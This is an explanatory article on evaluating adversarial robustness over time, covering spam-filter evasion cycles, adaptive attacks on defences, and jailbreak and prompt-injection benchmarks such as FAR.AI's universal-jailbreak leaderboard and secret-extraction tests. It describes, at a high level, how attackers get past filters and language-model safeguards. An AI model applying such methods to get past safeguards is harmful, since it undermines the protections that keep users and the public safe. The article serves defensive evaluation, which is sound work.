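# Measuring the security of a learning system over time: one-shot, streaming and cyclic tests

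## The cycle of attack and retraining

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker alters an email, a program or a typed request until the system handles it wrongly. The people who run the system eventually notice and change it, most often by retraining it with examples of the new attack included. The attackers then look for another way in. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field's first papers to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of spam would get it past a simple filter and leave the message readable. Many newcomers think the field began ten years later, with work on image-recognition networks.

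The security of a system that is repeatedly attacked and retrained is hard to measure. The usual test is to attack one version once and record the share of attacks that succeed. Whether that share is still accurate a month later depends on what attackers have found since and how quickly the operators have responded.

### Guards and targets

Many of the learning systems that face attackers are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes, in this case legitimate and malicious. A spam filter protects an inbox, and a malware detector protects a computer. A jailbreak detector checks what people type into a chatbot, or what the chatbot writes back, and cuts off the exchange when the text looks harmful. Attackers care about the classifier only because it stands between them and what it protects.

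In other cases the model is itself the target. A large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, produces text in reply to text. Its developers train it to refuse certain requests, and companies that build products on it add standing instructions of their own. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what these safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many different requests. Prompt injection comes from outside the conversation: somebody places hostile instructions in a web page or a document, and the model reads them while working for a user who knows nothing about it. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the weakness to the fact that a language model takes in data and instructions through the same channel. (They use "prompt injection"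 more broadly, to cover hostile instructions typed by the user as well.)

Developers can also put a detector in front of a model already trained to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model. If they do, testing the detector and the model separately can make the pair look safer than it is.

### Attacks and how to count them

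In an evasion attack, the attacker fools a trained system by changing its input, without changing the model. The changed input must still serve the attacker's purpose. Biggio and Roli give the example of malicious code, which has to get past the detector and still run. The changes can be simple, and Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers of one commercial phishing-page detector relied on cropping, masking or blurring images.

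In poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training examples so that the next version of the system makes errors that serve the attack. A language model trained on text scraped from the web faces this risk from the start. For a spam filter, much of the risk comes with retraining, the standard repair for evasion. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that attackers can reach the training data when operators retrain a classifier on what it receives in use.

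The most common measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the attacker gets the intended result. These two shares can differ widely. Suppose a tester tries 20 phrasings of each of 50 forbidden requests, and for 20 of the requests exactly one phrasing works. The attack success rate is 2 per cent if the tester counts attempts (20 of 1,000) and 40 per cent if the tester counts requests (20 of 50).

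For a detector, the corresponding figure is the false negative rate, the share of attacks it misses. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold lets fewer attacks through but blocks more legitimate inputs. A detector that blocked everything would have a false negative rate of zero, so the false negative rate is meaningful only when reported with the false positive rate.

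All these rates depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker changes method in response to the defence under test, while a non-adaptive one works through a fixed list of attacks, perhaps drawn up against a different system. An attacker can adapt without inside knowledge by sending trial inputs, seeing which ones the system accepts, and adjusting. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks made without knowledge of the system's workings black-box attacks, and rate them the most practical kind because the attacker needs only the interface open to any user.

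### Ordinary drift and adversarial drift

Concept drift, a change over time in the distribution of the data a model receives, happens even without an attacker. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) lists seasons, changed demand and ageing sensors among the causes. A spam filter might encounter drift every December, when shops send more legitimate advertising. If its error rate rises, retraining on recent mail is a reasonable fix, and the shops will not change their advertisements in response.

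Adversarial drift is a change in incoming data that attackers, such as spammers, cause by reacting to the deployed system. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) distinguish it from ordinary drift in three ways. First, only the malicious inputs change. Second, the change depends on which classifier is in use, because attackers study that classifier before they try to evade it. Third, attackers always aim to defeat the classifier, so a change in the malicious inputs that doesn't harm its performance doesn't count as adversarial drift.

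The dependence on the classifier causes the most trouble for measurement. Suppose two firms face the same spammers, and one filters by wording while the other filters by the sender's address. The spammers rewrite their messages to get past the first filter and change addresses to get past the second. A year of mail from the first firm records reactions to a wording filter, and nobody can tell from it how the spammers would have responded to a different filter. Sethi and Kantardzic see the same dependence as an advantage for the defender, because whoever designs the classifier has some control over which attacks will follow.

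The two sorts of drift are hard to tell apart from the data alone, and attackers can exploit that. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) deals with poisoned examples that look like the start of a genuine new pattern. A system that adapts automatically adapts to the wrong thing, or its operators use scarce labelling effort on the fakes. An attacker may also insert the fakes during a genuine change. The paper calls this kind of poisoning "adversarial concept drift", a term Sethi and Kantardzic use for evasion. Hinder and colleagues construct streams that drift in ways that commonly used drift detectors miss entirely.

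### One turn of the cycle

The history of spam filtering, as Biggio and Roli tell it, is detailed enough to follow one full turn.

The cycle starts when operators release a spam filter that judges the text of a message. Spammers respond by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. Some of these messages get through, but occasional successes do the defender little harm. The serious harm comes with the break, the first time an attacker finds a method that works reliably against the current version. In 2005, for example, spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached picture, which left no text for the filter to analyze. The time or effort from a version's release to its break is called its hold time, or attack delay in some papers.

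The next step is detection, which is difficult because the operator has no list of the messages that the filter got wrong. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a routine in which software watches the incoming stream for suspicious changes, without knowing which messages are spam. When the software raises an alarm, the operator pays people to label a sample. If the filter's accuracy on the sample has dropped, the alarm was genuine and the operator retrains the filter on the newly labelled messages. Each step takes time, and a false alarm wastes the labels.

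The repair time, or recovery time, runs from when an attack breaks the system until the defenders have detected the attack and an updated version stops it. To counter image spam, engineers stored signatures of known spam pictures and used character-recognition software to extract text from suspect ones. Retraining alone would not have been enough, because a filter that processes only text cannot learn to recognise pictures, however many examples it is trained on. Biggio and colleagues describe the designer's response as retraining on the new samples, adding features that can reveal the new attack, or both.

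The updated filter is the next release, and its hold time begins. Spammers then covered their pictures with random noise, which made them look like CAPTCHAs. Engineers responded by training classifiers on the images' visual features. Image spam later declined, and the spammers moved on to other tricks. The account gives the order of events but dates them only by year, which is too coarse to calculate a hold time or a repair time.

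*The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* presents a four-phase version of the cycle, taken from a description of Facebook's defence system. In the Attack phase, nobody has noticed the attack. In the Detect phase, the defenders know about it and are preparing a response. The Defense phase begins when the attack stops working, and the Mutate phase begins when the attacker realises this and looks for a way round the defence. The attacker controls Attack and Detect, which together make up the repair time, while the defender controls Defense and Mutate, which make up the hold time.

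### Proactive and reactive security

A defender can lengthen the hold time or shorten the repair time. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) divide defensive work in the same way. Proactive security raises δ<sub>P</sub>, the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade the system. Reactive security lowers δ<sub>R</sub>, the time the defenders need to detect the damage and retrain. They compare this to protecting a precious object, where thicker vault walls and better locks are proactive measures, and cameras and alarms are reactive ones.

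Biggio and colleagues had already described a proactive designer who, before release, imagines the likely attackers, simulates their attacks, fixes the weaknesses this exposes, and repeats the process. They claim only that this work delays each step of the arms race, so that the system stays secure for longer with less human attention. Sethi and colleagues hold that every system is eventually breached, and complain that purely preventive defences "drop the ball as soon as a system is compromised".

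The complaint is partly that researchers have divided the work. Those who study adversarial attacks have mostly tried to make evasion harder, while those who study streaming data have worked on detecting change and adapting to it, usually assuming that no attacker caused it. A defender needs both, but making evasion harder can also make successful attacks harder to detect and adapt to. For example, a filter that accepts only messages very close to known legitimate ones is hard to evade. An attacker who does evade it has had to imitate legitimate mail so well that the defender may not detect the attack, and a retrained filter may not be able to separate the attacker's messages from legitimate ones. Sethi and colleagues go on to examine this danger in experiments.

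### Three kinds of test

Standard methods of testing a classifier were not designed for adaptive attackers. Biggio and colleagues explain that these methods split one dataset into training and test sets and assume that the data in use will follow the same distribution. Such an attacker deliberately changes that distribution. Testers who want to account for attackers can choose from three designs.

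| Test | What stays frozen | Who adapts | What number comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | One version of the system at one time, with a set attack or attack budget | Nobody, or the attacker alone within the budget | One attack success rate, or one false negative rate at a stated false positive rate |
| Streaming | The dated inputs and their order | The defender, if the tester retrains along the way; otherwise nobody | Error rates by date and, with retraining, the time to recover after a change |
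| Cyclic | The rules and budget of each round | The attacker, and then the defender, round after round | Attack success rate by round, hold time and repair time |

In a one-shot test, an adaptive attacker can study the frozen system and design an attack for it. A cyclic test also requires the defender to respond and the attacker to face the updated system. Repeating a one-shot test every month with the same attacks does not make it cyclic. In a streaming test the attacks change over time, but they were recorded beforehand, so the defence under test cannot influence them.

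Laboratory versions of the cycle often simplify one side. A frozen opponent is an attacker or defender that the experimenter keeps unchanged while the other side adapts. A fresh attacker is trained from scratch against a finished defence that it had no part in shaping. It is usually easier to beat a familiar frozen opponent than a fresh attacker, so readers need to know which one a reported success rate refers to.

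Vassilev and colleagues point out that an evaluation of a language model measures its vulnerabilities at one moment. The assessment may change when somebody develops a new attack, when the developer collects more data after training, or when the model becomes more capable. They recommend continuous evaluation after deployment, but don't say whether attackers in those later evaluations should react to the defender's latest changes, as attackers do in a cyclic test but not in a repeated one-shot test.

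### Measures that accuracy leaves out

Sethi and colleagues argue that a defence meant to last needs its own metrics, which would be more useful than accuracy, precision (the share of flagged inputs that are malicious) or recall (the share of malicious inputs that the detector flags). They propose four metrics. Attack delay is the hold time. Difficulty of reverse engineering is how hard it is for an attacker to work out, by probing, what the classifier relies on. Detectability is the defender's chance of noticing an attack once it has begun, and recoverability is the ability to restore a working classifier afterwards.

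The proposal is closer to a list of requirements than a set of finished definitions. Attack delay, for instance, could be measured in days or in probes, and a patient attacker with many accounts can make a large number of probes in very few days. The four also need different tests. A one-shot test can measure attack delay in probes if the tester lets the attacker continue until the system breaks and counts the probes. Detectability requires a monitor running during the attack. To measure recoverability, somebody has to update the system after the break and then test it again. If that second test uses only the old attacks, it shows that the defenders have fixed one weakness, but not how long the updated system would hold against new attacks.

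## One-shot tests and what a single score leaves out

Most published figures for the security of a learning system come from one-shot tests, which end before the defender would start making repairs. These tests are useful, and some are very well made, but people quote the scores without the assumptions they depend on.

### How testers arrive at a score

A tester begins with a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker. Biggio and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In their spam example, the attacker wants to get as much spam as possible through the filter and knows exactly how it weighs each word. The attacker can add or disguise a limited number of words in each message but can't touch the filter's training data.

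These assumptions can matter more than the system does. Biggio and colleagues also examined a security check that compares a person's face and fingerprint with stored records. At a setting that admits 90 per cent of genuine users, it wrongly accepts about one impostor in 1,000, as long as impostors present their own faces and fingers. Give the impostor a perfect copy of the user's face and the figure rises to 10 per cent. With a perfect copy of the fingerprint it is about 70 per cent. (Nobody made any copies. The researchers substituted the genuine user's matching scores, and they concede that this may be too pessimistic.)

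The tester then picks the attacks, or a method for generating them, and sets a budget, which may be a number of attempts, an amount of computing or a week of an expert's time. Someone then has to judge which attacks worked. This is easy with a spam filter, because the message either reached the inbox or didn't. With a chatbot, the judge has to decide whether the reply would really help someone do harm. Researchers have often counted any reply that opened with a phrase of agreement as a success. In the podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, from The Cognitive Revolution, Adam Gleave of the nonprofit research group FAR.AI says this no longer works. Some developers now train models to answer in a cooperative tone but leave out the dangerous part, so a question about making explosives gets a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture.

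FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter judge, which counts a success only when three automated graders agree. One scores how fully the reply complies, another how relevant it is to the request, and the third how much of the harmful material on a checklist for that request it contains. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the replies that were not jailbreaks and missed 23.6 per cent of those that were, so a judge like this makes most systems look somewhat safer than they are.

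Finally, the tester averages the verdicts into one attack success rate. A system that always fails on one request in twenty gets the same 5 per cent as a system that fails one time in twenty on every request. An attacker with a particular request in mind gains nothing by retrying it against the first system, but will probably succeed against the second after enough attempts.

### From a point to a curve

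A tester who reports performance at only one attack strength can miss large differences between systems. Biggio and colleagues, whose framework first appeared in a journal in 2014, instead plotted performance against attack strength to produce a security evaluation curve.

The spam example used 20,000 emails from a public collection, arranged in date order. Eight filters, built with two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes, were trained on the first half and tested on the second. Attack strength was the number of words the attacker could change in each message. The filters add up a weight for each word, so the attacker changes the words with the largest weights first.

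The eight filters performed about equally well when no words were changed. As the number of changed words rose, their performance fell at very different rates, and one filter with a 20,000-word vocabulary stayed ahead until all eight had fallen to zero by 50 changed words. Testing only with no words changed, or only with 50, would have made the filters look equally secure.

Curves can also cross. In another experiment, Biggio and colleagues poisoned the training data of a program that looks for intrusions in network traffic, and measured attack strength as the share of the data the attacker had planted. Of the two settings they compared, the one that did slightly better without an attack became the worse once the attacker had planted about 1 per cent of the data. The other setting's performance hardly changed until the share passed 30 per cent. Which setting is more secure depends on how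 much data an attacker can plant, which a designer has to estimate separately.

A curve still covers only one kind of attack, at increasing strength. The plot of changed words would not include the attack by the spammers who put their messages inside pictures.

### The choice of attack

Researchers learned mainly from work on image recognition how much the choice of attack matters. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a program misclassify it. Attackers usually find these changes by following the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to increase the program's error the most.

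In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine had claimed that their defences would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Seven of the defences worked largely by making the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The usual attacks then failed, although images that would fool the program still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways around the missing gradients and defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. One of the remaining two defences trained the program on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues did not overturn the claims for this defence, and the program still classified 47 per cent of images correctly under attack.

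One sign that a test has gone wrong is an attack that fails even when it can change an image without limit. Such an attack should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image. If it fails, the attack is faulty, and its low success rate is no evidence that the defence works.

By 2020, nearly all designers of defences against adversarial examples were testing them with adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences and got past them all, with simpler attacks than the designers had used. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail, but it is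 a good reason to distrust a designer's own adaptive test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found much the same with defences for language models, most of which fell to adaptive attackers after their designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Athalye and colleagues note that one working attack is enough to show that attackers can get past a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can. One-shot tests are therefore much better for rejecting defences than for approving them. If a tester gets through 90 per cent of the time, the defence is weak under that threat model, whatever else the tester left out. But a success rate near zero could mean either a strong defence or a poor attacker. One-shot tests are still valuable because they can expose weak defences with little effort. They are also easy to repeat when the testers publish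 their code, as Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues did.

Certified defences avoid the problem of choosing attacks. Their designers prove mathematically that no change below a stated size can alter the program's answer on a given image. New attacks can't make such a guarantee expire, provided that they stay within the threat model and nobody changes the program. That is a real advantage over any score from a list of attacks. The guarantee has limits, though. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, mentions an attack designed to break certified defences. If the proofs are correct, such an attack has to work outside their terms, for example by making a larger change that people still overlook. (For language models, theorists also have an impossibility result about finite sets of guardrails.)

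### One mistake, used repeatedly

A certified program still makes ordinary mistakes, and an attacker may need only one. Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda* that robustness tests usually start from randomly chosen images, while a real attacker can often choose the image. Suppose the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the program gets one wrong, then submits that input repeatedly. If the program's error rate is r, finding the first mistake takes 1/r attempts on average, or 50 attempts at an error rate of 2 per cent.

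If the attacker has 10,000 attempts, the other 9,950 will succeed, so an average error rate of 2 per cent becomes an attack success rate of about 99.5 per cent. With m attempts and an average error rate of r, the attack success rate is (m − 1/r)/m, which approaches 100 per cent as m grows, however small r is. To hold this attacker to 5 per cent over 10,000 attempts, the program would need an ordinary error rate of about 0.01 per cent, and Goodfellow thinks that many tasks are too ambiguous to allow a rate that low.

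Training on adversarial examples doesn't help, because it leaves the ordinary mistakes in place and often adds to them. Randomizing the program's answers helps only up to a point, because the attacker looks for an input that the program usually gets wrong and submits it.

The calculation is a thought experiment, and it assumes that the attacker can search for mistakes safely. Goodfellow gives the example of someone who wears specially patterned glasses to try to fool a face-recognition system at a guarded entrance. The guard is likely to arrest them after a few failures, so a low average error rate deters them. It deters them much less if they can buy a copy of the system and practise at home. Someone testing fake images against a detector can upload them from anonymous accounts, without penalty when the detector catches most of them. They need only one image that passes, which they can then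 spread widely. The search also takes longer if the attacker needs a particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer.

Goodfellow concludes that a secure program will have to keep changing while it is in use. The simplest such program remembers every input and refuses to classify repeats, which brings the attacker's success rate back down to r or less. Goodfellow doesn't offer this as a practical defence. Legitimate users often submit the same input, as when two people receive the same email, and attackers can vary an input slightly each time. An attacker with a copy of the program could also find thousands of different inputs that it misclassifies in advance.

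For language models, the nearest equivalent is the universal jailbreak. A low average success rate across a long list of jailbreaks is little evidence of security if one of them is universal.

### The attacker's budget

An attacker who can't reuse a success can still keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

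1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, 63 per cent in 100, and 95 per cent in 300. Most patient attackers may therefore get through a system with a published attack success rate of 1 per cent.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts are seldom independent, however. A system with the same 1 per cent score is much safer if it always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others, because repeating a request then gains the attacker nothing. The share of requests that succeed stays at 1 per cent even after 100 attempts at each. If the attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts are more likely to succeed,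 and 63 per cent is too low. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to publish results by request and by number of attempts.

When no attack succeeds, statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of n failures in n attempts is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so after n failures the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 100 failures, the upper bound is still about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with another 100 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

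In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a language model's standing instructions and switched off the model's built-in safety filters. A second model tried to extract the secrets in rounds of ten attacks, developing the most successful attacks further in the next round. One defence was a short program that blocked any reply containing text from the instructions. Alone or combined with other defences, it allowed no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.) By the rule of three, the success rate of such attacks is below about one in 5,000.

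That bound is less reliable than it looks, because the attacks developed out of one another and so weren't independent. More seriously, the researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the exact secrets and for passages copied from the instructions, which is nearly the same check the defence uses. If the model had given away a secret in code, the reply could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak, and the bound doesn't account for such misses.

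Deep and colleagues' results for other defences show more clearly how the attacker's budget affects the outcome. After 25 rounds, five defences had leaked fragments, but the attacker had not fully compromised any of them. When the attack continued, all five broke, the earliest at round 39 and the last at round 277. The attacker typically made almost no progress for a long time and then extracted nearly everything in a single round, so a tester who stopped at round 25 would have had little warning that the defences would break.

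Attempts are also a poor unit of effort, because some take far more computing than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measure effort in the arithmetic operations a computer performs during an attack. They borrow the idea from the work factor in classical security, the computing effort needed to break a system. For each model and attack, they plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computing used so far. They summarise the curve by the computing needed for half the requests to succeed, and by the average risk gained per unit of computing.

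Researchers tested three attacks on ten small models that anyone can download. One attack applies ready-made templates, another has a second language model rewrite the request, and the third uses the gradient to search for a string of characters. Against one model with no safety training, all three reached 100 per cent success within ten steps. An ordinary report would have shown them as equal, yet the gradient search needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50 per cent.

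How much harder a larger model is to attack depends on the attack method. In one family, the gradient search needed about 20 times as much computing to reach the halfway mark on the largest model as on the smallest, but the templates needed only 2.8 times as much, and an attacker can choose the templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a model with a version that had extra safety training. When a second model rewrote the requests, the original was safer at low levels of computing and the retrained version was safer at higher levels. Against the gradient search, the retrained version was less safe at every level.

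None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, so the measured costs probably overstate what a skilled attacker would spend. They also cover only computing, whereas someone attacking a commercial chatbot pays the provider for each request and may lose the account.

### Pricing a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the budget in dollars. Timm and colleagues tested four flagship models in the summer of 2026. They combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information whose only likely use was harmful, and the other half stated a harmful aim more openly.

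Timm and colleagues tested attacks in three stages because running every attack on every request would have been impractical. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 new ones. They ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of those requests.

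| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The leaderboard is about as good as one-shot tests get. It used the same attacks, requests and graders for all four models, whereas developers had usually compared a model only with its own predecessor. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, presents the results as a way to check developers' claims independently. The test is good enough to show that a model's safeguards were poor, as it did for Grok 4.5, against which 77 per cent of one expert's attacks were universal.

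The exact prices are less certain than the order of the models, which stayed the same under every set of assumptions the researchers tried. The $58 is the total spending on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find just one, by screening each candidate on eight requests and testing the promising ones on about 100. For Grok 4.5, this was between $102 and $206 in the four domains where they found universal jailbreaks. Without the screening, it would have been between $719 and $954. Both estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

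The announcement says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "held", meaning that, according to the graders, no attack in the set succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in any domain. An attack that worked on 70 per cent would not have counted. If the graders missed 23.6 per cent of every attack's successes, an attack that actually worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and would not count either.

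Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because all the models had similar error rates. But they could compare the rate of missed jailbreaks only for Gemini and Grok. After they rechecked the disputed cases, their labelled sample for earlier Claude and GPT models contained no true jailbreaks, so they couldn't use it to estimate how often the graders would miss one.

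The $14,000 bound comes from the rule of three. If none of n candidates is universal, the share of universal ones is probably below 3/n, and an attacker should expect to try at least n/3 candidates before finding one. The bound is the cost of trying that many. It was the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and for Grok 4.5 in biology, the one domain where Grok wasn't broken. It mostly reflects the size of FAR.AI's test and can't show which of the unbroken systems is stronger. Statisticians call such results censored, because the test ended before a universal candidate was found.

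The bound also applies only to attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. Timm and colleagues left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's replies. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them on hundreds of requests would have been too expensive. According to The Cognitive Revolution's notes on the Gleave interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

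Cost was probably not the only obstacle. Comparing four models fairly means attacking them all in the same way, but finding out how strong any one of them is requires attacks designed for that model. It is hard to do both in one test because, as Tramèr and colleagues concluded, nobody can automate adaptive attacks. FAR.AI said that it chose comparability. It describes the result as a minimum standard and warns in the announcement that holding is "not a certificate of safety".

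### What happens after a break

A one-shot test doesn't measure how the defender responds to an attack, even if the test uses a perfect attacker with an unlimited budget. Two spam filters could have the same attack success rate in such a test, and each could have one weakness that lets through 1,000 malicious messages a day once spammers discover it. If the first company notices and repairs its filter in two days and the second takes 60, the first company's users will receive 2,000 malicious messages and the second's will receive 60,000.

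Detection can also stop an attack before it succeeds. FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts, many of them openly about weapons. A criminal who did the same might lose the account long before finding a universal jailbreak, in which case the dollar figures make the attack look easier than it is. Gleave thinks bans are a weak defence at present, because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply. The leaderboard scores only the models' replies, not whether the developers noticed the testing, so it doesn't show how much detection would hinder an attacker.

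Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because developers patch widely circulated prompts and the exact wording soon stops working. The underlying technique often still works in a new form. A tester who used only the original prompts would therefore record an improvement after each patch, even if attackers could reword them in an afternoon.

Testing again later helps only partly. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June and its successor, Grok 4.5, two weeks later. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks in biology against the older model, but none were against the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. The expert used the same attacks both times, so even the improvement in biology doesn't measure the newer model's hold time.

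## What theory proves about fixed and updated defences

Nobody can attack a real system in every possible way for a thousand rounds. Mathematicians can prove what would happen under such attacks, but only by simplifying the attacker, the defender or both. The results below cover fixed and updated defences, and they apply to real systems only as far as their assumptions hold.

### Moving the budget after each attack

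Security managers are often told to anticipate attacks instead of reacting to them. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) works out how much a defender loses by only reacting. It models a company's systems as a graph. Each point is a state, such as the attacker controlling the web server, and each link is a step from one state to another. The attacker collects a reward at each point they reach. The defender divides a fixed budget B among the links, and spending d on a link raises the attacker's cost of using it by d/w, where w is the link's attack surface, a measure of how hard the link is to defend.

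In each round the defender sets the allocation, the attacker sees it and picks a path, and the defender learns which links the attacker used. The defender doesn't know the rewards, or even that a link exists until the attacker attacks it.

Barth and colleagues compare the reactive defender with a hypothetical one who knows every attack in advance but must choose one allocation and keep it. Regret is the attacker's average profit per round against the reactive defender, minus its average profit from the same attacks against the best fixed allocation. The attacker's rewards are the same in both cases, so regret depends only on the difference between the costs the two defenders impose.

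The reactive defender gives each link a weight and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. After an attack, the defender raises the weight of every link on the attacker's path, multiplying it by a factor that is smaller for links with a large attack surface. Suppose the budget is 100, the factor is 2, and there are two known links, each with an attack surface of 1.

| Round | Budget on link 1 | Budget on link 2 | Link attacked | Attacker's cost |
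|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 1 | 67 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 20 |

The attacker pays 137 in total. The rival knows that two of the three attacks will use link 1, so it puts everything there and makes the attacker pay 200. The regret is 63 over three rounds, or 21 per round. For round 4, the weight of link 2 doubles and the split goes back to 67 and 33.

A defender who moved the whole budget to the last link attacked would do far worse, because an attacker could alternate between the links and pay nothing after the first round. Barth and colleagues avoid this by using a factor that falls towards 1 as the record grows, so that a single attack counts for less. With N links and T rounds, they prove that the regret is at most

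B√(log N / 2T) + B(log N + m)/T,

where m is the average of 1/w over the links. For ten links with an attack surface of 1, the bound is about 14 per cent of the budget after 100 rounds and 1.1 per cent after 10,000. It holds for every sequence of attacks, including those of an attacker who knows the defender's method.

They prove a similar result for the attacker's return, meaning total reward divided by total cost. Given enough rounds, the return against the reactive defender exceeds the return against the rival by no more than any chosen percentage, however small. In the two-link example, the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 10 per cent only after about 28,000 rounds. No reactive method can improve much on this in general. If the attacker tosses a coin to choose the link, past attacks don't help predict the next one, but by chance one link will be attacked more often, and the rival knows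 which.

A defender who reacts to attacks can also do better than one who plans ahead. Suppose one of ten identical-looking servers holds everything worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which server it is will spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return will be ten times what it would be against a planner who knew. A reactive defender learns from the attacks which server matters.

The theorem assumes that the defender sees every attack, can move the budget without penalty, and can survive any single attack. It also assumes that each extra unit of spending raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, whereas a software patch either closes a hole or doesn't. Barth and colleagues defend this last assumption by taking the view of a manager who funds whole teams rather than individual patches.

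A subtler weakness of the comparison with the rival is that it replays the same attacks against a different defence, although a real attacker facing the rival would have chosen other links. The rival is still a demanding standard, because the best allocation in hindsight costs the attacker at least as much as any fixed allocation could have guaranteed beforehand.

### The impossibility result for guardrails

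In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here include any rules, filters or classifiers that decide which prompts a language model may answer. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the result in June 2026 as a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved.

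The argument uses Gregory Chaitin's later version of Gödel's theorem, which is about the lengths of computer programs. It starts from a policy that blocks infinitely many prompts. This is easy to arrange, because a forbidden prompt can always be lengthened by putting harmless text in front of it. For a large number n, the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

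Suppose a checker that accepts only valid proofs could confirm the statement for one of them. A program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, and output the first prompt for which the checker confirms the statement. The program has to contain the number n, but writing n takes only about log<sub>2</sub> n bits (20 bits for a million), and the rest of the program stays the same length however large n is. For a large enough n, the program would therefore be shorter than n bits, yet it would output a prompt that no program shorter than n bits can output. This is a contradiction, so for such n the checker can never confirm the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

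This proves less than the announcement suggests. The unprovable truths are about the lengths of programs, and the policy already blocks the prompts they describe. A filter can block a prompt without computing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a finite set of guardrails that no adversarial prompt gets past, so any correct impossibility theorem must require the system to remain useful. Vassilev also argues informally that language is so ambiguous that attackers have practically unlimited ways to disguise a request, which supports the practical conclusion better than the proof does.

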